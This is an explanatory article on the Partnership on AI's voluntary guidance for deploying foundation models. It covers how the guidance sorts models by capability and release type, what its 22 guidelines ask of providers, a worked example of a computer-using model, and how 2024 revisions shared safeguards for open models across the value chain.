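# Multistakeholder Guidance for Deploying Foundation Models

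## What is multistakeholder guidance for foundation models?

Multistakeholder guidance for foundation models is voluntary advice on building and releasing large AI models, written jointly by people from AI companies, charities, universities, advocacy groups and sometimes governments. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit founded by large technology companies in 2016, published the main example, the Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment, in October 2023 and expanded it in 2024. The guidance recommends different practices to developers depending on how capable a model is and how they plan to release it.

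AI companies also write such guidance on their own. They know their models best, but they earn money by releasing them, so contributors with no product to sell may ask for tests or delays that a company would leave out. Critics of mixed authorship worry that a charity's name on the cover instead lends credibility to a text the companies would have written anyway.

### Foundation models and what deploying one involves

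A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that others can build many applications on. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), the Partnership on AI applies the term to all models "with generally applicable functions" that can be used in many contexts. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. The guidance's web edition also lists image and video generators, coding assistants, voice-imitation tools and some scientific models.

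A model provider trains a foundation model for others to build on. It is one link in a value chain, the series of organisations a model passes through before it reaches the people it affects. For example, a software firm might rent access to a language model, use it to build a tool that drafts discharge notes, and sell the tool to a hospital. The provider trained the model, a cloud company runs it, the software firm is the application developer, and the doctor is the user. The patient never uses the tool but bears the consequences. If the model tends to invent drug doses, every product built on it may inherit the fault. The software firm may be unable to trace the fault to its source, and the provider may not know that the hospital uses its model.

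Deploying a model means making it available to people outside the team that built it. Most of the work comes before and after the launch. Before launch, a provider tests the model, often with "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. It also decides who gets access and on what terms, and writes documentation for application developers. After launch, it watches for misuse, deals with incidents, issues updates and eventually retires the model. The Partnership on AI suggests that providers go through the guidance again when they make a large update, such as adding video to a text-only model or connecting a model to live databases.

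### Downloadable weights and controlled access

The release type, meaning how a provider makes a model available, affects what the provider can do later more than any other choice. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the provider's help.

The Partnership on AI distinguishes four release types:

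- Open access: the provider publishes the weights, and sometimes the code and training data too.
- Restricted access: people use the model through the provider's interface or a hosted service and never possess it.
- Closed development: only the provider's staff and a few outside testers can reach the model.
- Research release: the provider shares a limited model to demonstrate an idea, and anyone wanting a commercial product would have to do much more work on it.

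Under restricted access, requests pass through a service that the provider controls. The provider can log or refuse requests, ban users, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or switch the model off. It loses nearly all of these powers once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model a little further, which is known as fine-tuning, and so weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. PAI recommends that providers of some open models try this before release to find out how easily their safety measures can be removed. It also concedes that a developer who has released weights openly is "in effect" unable to decommission the systems that others build with them. Theft of the weights has much the same result as open release, which is one reason security matters even to a company that doesn't plan to publish them.

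Restricted access is still not right for every model. Outside researchers can examine an open model without asking permission, and small firms can adapt it without depending on a supplier. When the Partnership on AI (2023) announced the guidance, Madhulika Srikumar, who led the drafting, cited user choice, innovation and scientific advancement as reasons to keep both open and restricted access available. Restricted access also protects people only as far as the provider uses its controls well. But the two routes call for different advice. The publisher of an open model cannot cut off abusive users, whereas a hosted provider has better tools than a licence forbidding harmful uses and should use them.

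### Four kinds of author

By the end of 2023, four kinds of author were writing guidance for AI developers. One kind was the individual company. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to set out which safeguards it would adopt as its own models became more dangerous.

Companies can also act as a group, as seven did in July 2023 when they agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies agreed, among other things, to carry out security testing, treat model weights as core intellectual property, work on watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. The authorship of the commitments is somewhat unclear.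 AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, files *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* as a private-sector text, although the White House obtained the commitments and published them.

Company-written guidance can come from one developer or a group of developers. Governments can also write guidance, and it is not necessarily binding either. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the advocacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the framework is voluntary.

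Guidance is multistakeholder when people from several sectors draft it. If a company collects comments from charities but settles the text alone, the guidance is still company-written. People from more than 40 institutions took part in producing the PAI guidance, including model providers, universities and civil-society bodies (organisations that are neither companies nor part of a government).

Some definitions are stricter. In *Regulating Reality* (2025), Leibowicz uses one from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. It requires different sectors to work towards a common goal and "consciously deal with power and conflict". A process that included ten charities could fail that test if nobody discussed who had the final say. Even passing the test does not make a process representative of the public. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that participants in participatory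 governance in general have usually selected themselves, so their conclusions have a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

### The Partnership on AI

PAI's anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, credits Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft with founding it in 2016, while its page *Transparency and Governance* describes the founders as a coalition from technology companies, civil society and universities. Apple joined in 2017. PAI had 119 member organisations in 17 countries in 2023, according to the *PAI annual report 2023* (2024), and 128 partners in 16 countries, according to the *Annual Report 2024*. The partner list in the *Annual Report 2025* includes Apple, OpenAI, the BBC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a government body. PAI publishes voluntary guidance on several subjects, including AI-generated media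 and the treatment of workers who label training data.

Sources disagree on whether PAI is a civil-society body. Of two 2019 overviews of AI ethics, *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* lists PAI under "Initiatives from companies", while *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* treats it as the only group whose membership is both truly global and multistakeholder. The second description fits better by headcount. VentureBeat reported in 2020, in *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, that over half of PAI's more than 100 members were nonprofit, civic or human-rights groups. Leibowicz also writes that most partners have been civil-society organisations since the beginning, though she is not an independent source, having worked on PAI's projects.

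The critics were concerned with power, which a headcount does not measure. The harshest account is The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was then a PAI member. In late 2018, PAI's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of risk-scoring algorithms in decisions about jailing people before trial. The Media Lab researchers opposed such tools outright and thought the draft treated the problem as one of better data. One of them wrote in an internal email that "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI". In response, PAI's staff added to the final text that many experts think nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. The former researcher called this a "meek concession", and an easy one, since none of PAI's major companies sold pretrial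 scoring tools.

The digital-rights group Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had seen no sign that PAI had changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and accepted that PAI would never share that position. In *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*, an interview with VentureBeat, Terah Lyons, then PAI's head, acknowledged that people might see PAI as a "fig leaf for industry".

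These complaints concern other projects and predate the deployment guidance by at least three years. They are a reason to look closely at how PAI wrote the guidance, but they don't establish what it contains. The most neutral description of PAI is probably a nonprofit that convenes companies and civil-society organizations, whichever side turns out to have more influence.

### The sequence of events in 2023

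PAI began this work before the official activity that summer. It formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI in December 2022 and started formal work on the guidance with a workshop in April 2023, which IBM co-hosted.

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. PAI welcomed them in *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) but added that "more voices are needed" to turn them into guardrails with some accountability. It promised a first version of its own text, then called Shared Protocols, for October. Later in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on the most advanced models. Eight more companies joined the White House commitments on 12 September. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary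 Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls the commitments a "bridge to government action".

The Partnership on AI (PAI) released its guidance for public comment in London on 24 October. PAI presented it as a complement to "single stakeholder approaches", and its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, called it the first comprehensive guidance for model providers. PAI timed the release to come shortly before the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK government was hosting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the announcement, Francesca Rossi of IBM, a PAI board member, urged policymakers at the summit to involve a wider range of people.

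Five of the seven companies that made the July commitments also had staff in the working group behind the PAI guidance, according to its list of contributors, so the guidance was not just a response from outsiders. Within about three months, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises at the White House, founded an industry body and helped to draft a multistakeholder document.

### Independence, authority and adoption

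Both supporters and critics of multistakeholder guidance often confuse its independence, authority and adoption. Independence is the freedom to ask for things that developers would not choose for themselves. The Partnership on AI (PAI) uses the word more narrowly when it assures readers that its partners never "individually dictate" its decisions. A body could be safe from pressure by any one company and still be unable to ask for something that all its member companies dislike. Authority is the weight that regulators, courts, auditors or developers give a document. Adoption means that a developer does what the guidance recommends because of the guidance, rather than for other reasons.

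A guide can be independent without having any of these other qualities. Suppose two nurses' unions, a patients' charity and a university write a short guide to releasing medical foundation models. They take no money from AI companies, and they ask every provider to let an outside laboratory check a model for dosage errors for three months before anyone can download the weights. Providers dislike the delay and ignore the guide, and no regulator mentions it.

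If a patient is then harmed and a judge cites the guide as evidence of what a careful provider would have done, the guide has authority, even if no company has yet changed its release schedule. If three providers had written the guide instead, they would have removed the delay and kept a milder request to log dosage errors. One of them might start a log because the guide suggested it. The guide would then have been adopted, but it would not be independent or have any authority with a court or regulator.

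Adoption is the hardest of these to observe. A fourth provider may have kept such a log for years because its insurer required it, yet it would appear to be the guide's most faithful follower. This confusion easily arises with the PAI guidance, which the Partnership on AI describes partly as a chance for model providers to share "emerging internal best practices". If a listed practice came from a company's own routine, that company can comply in full without having changed anything.

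## What does the Partnership on AI's guidance ask of a developer?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) provides its guidance through a form on its website. A model provider chooses one of three model types and one of four release types, then says whether the release is a significant update to an existing model. The site then lists the practices for that combination. The procedure includes no step for PAI or anyone else to check the provider's answers. When PAI launched the guidance, it described the contents as "guidelines for voluntary action".

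### Choosing a model type

PAI sorts models by capability into "Specialized Narrow Purpose", "Advanced Narrow and General Purpose" and "Paradigm-shifting or Frontier", or specialised, advanced and frontier for short. Each type has its own test questions, and a type applies if the answer to any of them is "yes".

| Model type | Test questions | PAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Does the model have a narrow, well-defined domain or task? Are its capabilities less applicable across contexts? Does it present a lower risk of misuse? | Music generators |
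| Advanced | Can it generate text, audio or video that people struggle to tell from reality? Could it help with impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks? Is it applicable across many contexts? Does it handle several kinds of media? | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude, Bard, Llama, GitHub Copilot, voice imitation, scientific models |
| Frontier | Do its capabilities go significantly beyond the current state of the art? Do its parameters or computing power greatly exceed current standards? Does it show self-learning beyond that of current AI? Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world? | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

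Many models meet the tests for more than one type. In doubtful cases, PAI tells the provider to choose the type of higher capability. For example, a model that only designs proteins looks specialised because its task is narrow, but if it could help someone design a toxin, it also meets a test for the advanced type and belongs there. PAI considers this a strength of the scheme, which does not rank models by size or generality alone.

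The rule can also contradict PAI's own example. A music generator that can produce a convincing recording of a singer who never sang the song meets the advanced test for realistic synthetic audio, so it moves up a type. For an open release, a provider that classifies the model by the questions rather than the example gets 19 guidelines instead of ten.

Most of the frontier questions compare a model with "current" AI, so a model can drop out of the frontier type without changing if competitors catch up. The question about real-world actions makes no such comparison, so a model that qualifies under it will still qualify however common the ability becomes. PAI doesn't define "self-learning" or say how far beyond the state of the art counts as "significantly" beyond it.

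### Choosing a release type

The provider chooses the release method it plans to start with: open access, restricted access, closed development or research release. A company that releases in phases selects its current phase and returns to the site for each new one. If it moved from closed development to restricted access and later published the weights, it would read three different lists of guidelines.

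PAI's rule for doubtful cases covers model types but not release types, which can also overlap. For example, a university might fine-tune an existing language model and publish the weights to demonstrate a new method. Publishing the weights makes this open access, and sharing a fine-tuned version of an existing model makes it a research release. For an advanced model, open access brings 19 guidelines and a research release brings ten. PAI explains that the research category is for experiments of limited usefulness and the others are for full production models. That settles the easy cases, but a fine-tuned model can be both an experiment and something that thousands of people download and use.

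A release counts as a significant update if it drastically enhances the model, poses new risks that need more evaluation, or meaningfully widens its beneficial and harmful uses. The provider then goes through the list for its combination again. PAI has no separate list for updates and only encourages providers to renew their checks "as needed". A company that improves its model slightly every few weeks could go a long time without triggering a review.

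### The 22 guidelines

Every list draws on the same stock of 22 guidelines. The Partnership on AI arranges them in four groups:

- Research and development: scan for novel risks; practise responsible iteration; assess security vulnerabilities; produce a "pre-systems card"; set up risk management structures.
- Pre-deployment: evaluate the model internally; arrange external evaluations; carry out red-teaming and share the findings; report publicly on the model's impacts and "key ingredients"; write documentation for application developers; establish safeguards against unsafe uses.
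- Post-deployment: monitor deployed systems; report incidents; establish decommissioning policies; help to develop standards for transparency reports.
- Societal impact: support third-party inspection of models and training data; source labour responsibly; carry out human rights due diligence; open feedback channels along the value chain; measure and disclose environmental impacts; disclose synthetic content; measure and disclose severe labour-market risks.

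The last and largest group applies throughout a model's life. It covers harms a company might cause even if its model never did anything dangerous, such as underpaying the people who label its training data.

Each guideline has a one-sentence description followed by two sets of practices. PAI defines baseline practices as "suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance" and recommended practices as ways to exceed that minimum "where applicable". For incident reporting, the baseline is to give outsiders and staff a secure way to report safety problems, and to notify regulators and partners of critical incidents. The recommended practices include sending anonymised data to shared incident databases. A few guidelines also list "implementation resources", which are outside organisations or documents that can help.

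A provider that follows every baseline practice can truthfully claim to meet the guidance, even if it follows none of the recommended ones. So it matters a lot whether a practice is baseline or recommended, and PAI sometimes makes the same practice baseline for one combination and recommended for another.

### Five guidelines in detail

All 22 guidelines apply only to frontier models with restricted access, and PAI's wording is generally fullest for that combination.

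**Responsible iteration** means building and releasing a model in small steps, with tests in between. PAI recommends it only for frontier models. As a baseline, the provider forecasts the model's capabilities before development begins. It starts on a smaller scale, tests for risks, addresses them and revises the forecast. It then deploys the model in "limited, experimental environments" to study the effects before considering a full launch, and adapts its plans to what it learns. Beyond the baseline, PAI recommends that the provider document each step, share the documents with government bodies as required, and seek feedback from experts and affected users.

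The forecast is probably the most useful part, because it lets the provider find out that it was wrong. If a provider expected its small version to write simple scripts but the model finds security holes, the provider learns that it doesn't understand what it is building. But PAI doesn't specify how small the early version should be, how long the limited deployment should last, or how big a surprise should halt the work. It describes the whole practice as "an emerging and less-explored guardrail". On the website, the baseline for closed and research releases of frontier models leaves out the forecast and the limited deployment.

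**The pre-systems card** is a plan that the provider writes before research on a frontier model begins. The name comes from the "system cards" that developers publish with a finished model to describe its tests and known risks. The baseline practice is for the card to describe quality management plans, the approach to training data, planned tests and safety evaluations, responsible-AI practices and the development team. The provider updates the card as work continues and submits it to regulators where they require it.

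If outsiders could see such a card, they could compare the plan with the published results and notice that a promised test was missing. PAI's description of the guideline begins with the word "disclose", but regulators are the only recipients named in the baseline practices, and only where a review is compulsory. Sharing the card with independent experts is a recommended practice. In a country where no review is compulsory, a provider could arguably meet the baseline without showing the card to anyone outside the company.

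PAI also recommends a written "safety case", but does not include it in the baseline. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. PAI's version explains why the model is safe enough to develop. A later paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), recommends that developers promise to hold back future systems until internal reviewers have accepted a safety case, and that they keep the case up to date after deployment. PAI attaches no consequence to a weak or missing safety case. The 2024 paper also suggests that early safety cases can simply spell out arguments already implicit in developers' existing documents, which weakens the most obvious reason for making them optional, the effort involved.

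**External evaluation** means letting people outside the company test the model before release. PAI includes it for advanced models with open or restricted access, and for frontier models with restricted access or a research release. The provider gives outside researchers controlled access, consults independent third parties to audit the model, and prevents leaks during the tests. It then addresses the risks found, adapts its deployment plans, and publishes the methods and results unless doing so would be harmful enough to justify withholding them. The recommended practices include panels, focus groups and work on audits for specific uses of a model.

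For frontier models, PAI adds that evaluators should have "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time". This matters because an evaluator with four days and an ordinary chat window will probably miss a danger that would appear after a month of work with the safety filters switched off. The sentence is missing from the advanced version. Even for frontier models, the provider decides what is sufficient, chooses the evaluators and writes the public report. PAI does not ask the provider to let evaluators publish their own findings. PAI notes that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge", and the one resource it suggests is the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body.

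**Safeguards against unsafe use** limit the harm people can do with a finished model. For a frontier model with restricted access, the baseline is to build safety features into the model and its interface, and to publish terms of use that prohibit harmful applications and explain how the provider enforces them. The baseline also includes limiting access by approving applications, verifying customers' identity or eligibility, capping the rate of requests and filtering content. The provider keeps testing these controls, including against jailbreaking, in which users phrase requests to get around a model's refusals. The recommended practices include working with other companies and civil society to spot new threats, and making sure users read and understand the terms.

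PAI varies this guideline by release type more than most of its others. The publisher of an advanced open model cannot verify customers or cap requests, so PAI asks it to use a licence that prohibits harmful applications and to build in safety features that people can't easily remove. The licence is hard to enforce, though, and fine-tuning can undo the safety features. PAI has no such guideline for closed development, presumably because the public can't access the model, although staff can still misuse it.

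**Decommissioning** means taking a model out of use. As a baseline, the provider sets criteria in advance for when a problem should lead it to restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs, or retire it permanently. PAI also recommends that the provider keep monitoring a retired model for security problems and effects on the products built with it. For an advanced open model, the criteria cover when to stop hosting it or change its licence. Specialised models have no decommissioning guideline, though PAI's advice on monitoring them mentions retiring support as an option.

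Writing the criteria for withdrawing a model in advance is useful because a company is least likely to think clearly about the decision when it has just had a serious incident and thousands of customers depend on the model. PAI leaves the criteria entirely to the provider. A company could follow the baseline by writing that it will retire a model after "repeated severe harm", without ever defining "severe".

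### Does the list grow with capability and availability?

The Partnership on AI describes its guidelines as "more extensive for more capable models and more available release types". Readers can check this by counting the guidelines on the website for each combination of model capability and release type.

| Model type | Open access | Restricted access | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
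| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | No list, only advice | 22 | 8 | 13 |

The claim about capability holds wherever there is a list of practices to count, since the number never falls as models become more capable. It stays at five for specialised and advanced models in closed development, but the content becomes stricter. Scanning for novel risks and testing security are recommended practices for a closed specialised model but baseline practices for a closed advanced one.

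Some practices move in the other direction, which the count does not show. Third-party inspection of models and training data is a baseline practice for a specialised model with restricted access, only recommended for an advanced model with restricted access, and baseline again for a frontier model. There is no obvious reason why a company should have to open a music generator to auditors but not a general-purpose chatbot, so this may be a drafting error. Similarly, there is a guideline devoted to red-teaming for frontier models in closed development but not for frontier research releases, although only the research releases are available to outsiders. Other guidelines for research releases do mention red-teaming, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

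The number of guidelines rises less consistently with availability. For every model type, it increases from closed development to research release, and again to restricted access. Open access makes a model the most available, but it never brings more guidelines than restricted access, and it brings one fewer for specialised models, where it omits third-party inspection. PAI may have assumed that outsiders can inspect an open model without the provider's help. They can inspect the weights, but the guideline also covers training data, which many open releases don't include.

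Advanced models have 19 guidelines under both open and restricted access, but the open versions are often less demanding. With restricted access, the provider sets up ongoing monitoring of the deployed model, while with open access it monitors user feedback, for example by reading comments on GitHub, a site where developers share code. This is sensible, since nobody can monitor copies of a model on other people's computers. But the practices therefore become weaker when the provider loses control, which is the opposite of what "scaling" suggests.

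PAI gives no list for frontier open models. It recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have confidence in their risk management. It adds that open access may become viable "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated", but doesn't say who would judge this. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a possible staged release. The developer first offers trusted partners or the public access to the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. During this period, it finds out what the model can do and looks for dangerous features. It does more safety training if necessary, then releases the weights if it is confident, by its own judgment, that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

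Without a list, a provider that publishes a frontier model's weights gets no advice from PAI on which tests to run first. It could use the 19 guidelines for advanced open models, though PAI doesn't suggest this. One could read the missing list as the strictest entry in the table, a way to discourage such releases without banning them.

These counts are based on the website, and PAI has published other versions. In November 2024 it issued three checklists under the title *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, and the one for advanced open models names who in the value chain should act on each piece of advice. The list for closed frontier models has eight headings both on the website and in the checklist, but the content differs. On the website, the text for the pre-systems card appears under the heading about security vulnerabilities, which looks like a copying error. The checklist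 has the proper security text and no pre-systems card, so whether the developer should write one depends on the version.

### A worked example: a model that can use a computer

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model in 2026. It performs about as well as rival models, and training it took a typical amount of computing power for that year. Customers reach it through an API. One feature lets the model operate a computer. It receives screenshots and can move the cursor, click and type. A customer might ask it to fill in a month of expense claims.

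The model is not specialised. It meets several tests for the advanced type, because it is useful in many contexts and writes text that people can't easily tell from a person's. The company can answer "no" to the frontier type's questions about capabilities, computing power and self-learning, because the model isn't ahead of its rivals in any way. But the company lets the model act directly in the real world through a released interface, so it must answer "yes" to one question, which is enough to classify the model as frontier.

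The API makes this a restricted access release. If the company's previous model could only chat, the new feature would probably also count as a significant update. So all 22 guidelines apply. Without the computer feature, the model would count as advanced and only 19 would apply. The other three are responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and the disclosure of severe labour-market risks. Some of the 19 are also stricter with the feature. For instance, choosing outside red-teamers who are independent enough to look for flaws objectively moves from the recommended practices to the baseline.

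A company that relied on PAI's examples would reach a different answer. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI's website still listed GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as advanced models, although Google had renamed Bard as Gemini in 2024. These examples made sense in October 2023, when chatbots mostly returned text. Leading chatbots can now use many kinds of tools, so if providers applied the question about real-world actions strictly, most general-purpose products would count as frontier models, and the type would no longer be limited to the few models that are ahead of the rest.

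The checklist for frontier models with restricted access in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* adds the term "agentic AI" to the criterion about real-world actions, so there is little doubt that a computer-using model meets it. But under the checklist, a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria, and the company could argue that one out of four is not "some". The website's wording doesn't allow that argument, and the rule about doubtful cases would push the company towards the higher type anyway.

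The wording could also let a company avoid the frontier type by changing how it packages its model. The website asks whether the provider enables real-world actions through what it releases. If the company sold only text responses, and a customer wrote software that turned them into clicks, the company could answer "no", even though the same model would be filling in the same expense claims.

Timing is also a problem, because a provider is supposed to write the pre-systems card before research begins, when it may not yet know that its model will be a frontier one. If it decides after training to add computer use, it can write a card for the new feature, but it is too late to write one for the underlying model. PAI's advice to forecast capabilities before development would help, but that advice also applies only to frontier models.

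Very little of what the classification adds is about models that use computers. None of the 22 guidelines mentions asking a user to confirm a payment or limiting which programs a model may open. The closest ones cover general practices, such as studying risks from unexpected downstream environments and trying the model out in limited settings first. A careful company could work out good rules for a computer-using model from these, but it would have to do most of that work itself.

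### What PAI leaves to the developer

Some of the practices are specific enough for an outsider to check. The guidance asks providers to pay data workers above the local living wage, or hire contractors that do, and to let workers opt out of tasks. The "key ingredient list" for an advanced model can include computing power, parameters, architecture and the approach to training data, though the word "can" makes this a weaker request. The guidance also specifies what the pre-systems card should contain.

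PAI's definitions of the model types contain no numbers, so two honest people could disagree about whether a model "greatly exceeds" current standards. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines of July 2025 define a general-purpose model partly by whether its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, a measure of the total calculations performed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company can calculate whether it has passed that threshold, and a regulator can check the result. However, the threshold marks where the general-purpose category begins, not the frontier, so it isn't an alternative to PAI's definition of its top type.

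Computing power is a poor guide to danger, since a small model trained on biological data may be riskier than a large one trained on novels, and any numerical threshold goes out of date as hardware improves. PAI made its guidance flexible partly so that it could keep up with the technology, and it promised regular updates to its categories. Flexible guidance still needs updating, though, and PAI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page, which collects its posts on this work, had nothing newer than November 2024 when last copied in August 2026.

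The most important decision that PAI leaves open is when to stop a release. In its baseline on risk management, which applies to almost every combination, PAI asks companies to set up structures that define, among other things, "when a model should not be released", so each company writes its own stopping rule. After the tests, PAI usually tells providers to address the identified risks and adapt deployment plans "accordingly". If outside evaluators found that a model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus, the provider could cancel the release, delay it by a week, or add a filter and launch on schedule, and in each case claim to have adapted its plans.

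Other proposals from the same year tie what a developer must do to its test results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did this for the company's own models, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) sketches a scheme for frontier developers in general. If assessments find that a model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks to public safety, even after later improvements, the scheme adds no further restrictions. If some uses would be severely dangerous and others safe, the developer adds measures such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and strict monitoring. PAI recommends several of the same measures, but the list for each provider depends on the model and release types it selected, and a bad test result doesn't add anything to the list.

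PAI can reasonably reply that it never intended a comprehensive set of instructions, and that a fixed cut-off is only as good as the test behind it. If auditing is still an open challenge, as PAI maintains in its notes, a provider could cite a pass on an unreliable test to answer critics. But an unreliable test is also a reason to agree in advance on what a bad result would mean, because otherwise the provider can always blame the test.

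PAI asks for thresholds only for labour-market effects. It says providers of frontier models with restricted access should set "clear thresholds" for when job losses or similar effects are severe enough to disclose, consult experts and affected communities about them, and review them regularly. The provider still chooses the thresholds, and crossing one leads only to disclosure. PAI has no similar practice for biological or cyber risks, where thresholds agreed with outsiders would arguably be more useful.

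## How did the guidance change for open models and for firms that build on them?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) addressed the 2023 version of its guidance to model providers alone. On its website, PAI attributes this choice to providers' "outsized impact on the ecosystem" and the lack of rules or shared practices for them. That approach suits hosted models much better than open ones, because a provider loses control of an open model once people have downloaded the weights, and someone else may already have changed it.

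The main point PAI took from the public comments was that responsibility extends beyond providers as models become easier to obtain and adapt, according to its November 2024 post *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. PAI's 2024 documents summarise the comments in a sentence or two and don't name the commenters, so a reader can't tell whether the pressure came from providers, who would gain by sharing responsibility, or from civil society.

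### From the April workshop to the November checklists

Developers released 149 new foundation models in 2023, and 65.7% of them were open, up from 33.3% in 2021, according to Stanford's AI Index, which PAI quoted in its post *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (April 2024). Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) describes PAI as recommending against the open release of the most powerful models. That is a little stronger than PAI's advice, which was to start with staged rollouts and restricted access.

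In early 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to handle models with downloadable weights. PAI replied in *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) that safeguards for any model should rest on evidence and target identified risks. On 11 April, PAI and GitHub held a workshop where 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society discussed which safeguards suit open models and who in the value chain should apply each one.

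The Partnership on AI (PAI) was fairly sympathetic to openness. After the workshop, it wrote that research had not yet found that open models pose significantly greater safety risks than closed ones. But it thought open models might make it easier to produce nonconsensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material. It promised detailed results before the May AI summit in Seoul but didn't publish them until 11 July.

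The results appeared in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024). The report's map of the value chain is probably its most useful addition. PAI's earlier list of actors went straight from model providers to application developers, and the new map adds two groups between them. Model adapters modify a model for a particular purpose, as the makers of Meditron did when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama for medicine. Hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub let people find and download models, and some also run the models for them. The map also adds distribution platforms, such as app stores and social networks, and organisations that evaluate models.

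The map is not meant to be read as a straight line, since fine-tuning may happen several times or never, and one company can fill several roles. With a closed model, a single firm may do everything from training to distribution, which makes it easier to say who is responsible but harder for outsiders to see what is happening.

PAI published a companion post, *From Code to Consumer*, on the same day. It focuses on application developers, who build assistants that can act on a user's behalf. GitHub also endorsed the report, calling it "an important step forward" in *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), where it reports having some 1.6 million AI-related repositories on its site. As host, GitHub had an interest in the outcome, since any duty the workshop gave to hosting services could fall on GitHub itself.

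On 26 November 2024, the Partnership on AI announced its three checklists: one for frontier models with restricted access, one for frontier models in closed development, and one for advanced open models. The open-model checklist repeats the July report's 15 safeguards almost word for word.

### Who is responsible for each safeguard

For each safeguard, Srikumar and colleagues name one or more main actors and often secondary actors who should "consider, adapt, or support" it. They present these assignments as an initial consensus from the workshop. In the table, "lead" means a main actor and "support" means a secondary one.

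| Safeguard | Provider | Adapter | Hosting service | Application developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and filter training data | Lead | Support | | |
| Test for safety and misuse, internally and externally | Lead | Support | | Support |
| Disclose AI-generated content | Lead | | | Lead |
| Give guidance and tools to downstream users | Lead | Support | | |
| Publish a licence that bans harmful uses | Lead | | | |
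| Moderate hosted models | | | Lead | |
| Add safety measures for the specific use | | Lead | | Lead |
| Release in stages | Lead | | | |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Lead | Support | | |
| Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Lead | | | |
| Monitor misuse and user feedback | Lead | Support | Support | Lead |
| Set up incident reporting | Lead | Support | Lead | Lead |
| Penalise people who break the rules | | | Lead | Lead |
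| Plan for withdrawal and incident response | Lead | Support | Lead | |
| Publish transparency reports | Lead | | Lead | Lead |

The provider still leads on 12 of the 15, seven of them alone. It can finish, or at least start, all seven before anyone downloads the weights, which makes sense because it loses control afterwards.

The adapter leads on only one safeguard, jointly with the application developer, although adapting a model is how someone would remove the provider's safety training. Srikumar and colleagues describe this part of the value chain as new and fast-changing, and suggest that it may deserve closer attention from policymakers as it matures. Adapters also range from well-funded companies to individuals working at home, so it is hard to write one set of duties for all of them. But a careful adapter could reasonably lead on at least one more safeguard, repeating the safety tests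 after changing the model.

### One misuse risk through the whole chain

The July report explains how the sharing works using the example of sexual images of real people made without their consent. Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image generator. Someone fine-tunes it to produce fake nudes and uploads the new version to a hosting service, and a small firm builds an app with it.

The provider can act first by screening its training data for harmful content and building in filters that block harmful images. Against child sexual abuse material, Srikumar and colleagues recommend comparing the data with databases of known images and separating pictures of children from adult sexual content. But a provider can't find everything in a very large dataset, and fine-tuning can bring back what it removed. The provider can also publish a licence that forbids generating harmful images, but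 usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence, and it must first find out who broke the terms.

The adapter can keep the provider's filters or add stronger ones, and a firm that adapts the generator for fashion design has good reason to do so. In this example, however, the adapter is the person causing the problem, so advice to adapters doesn't help.

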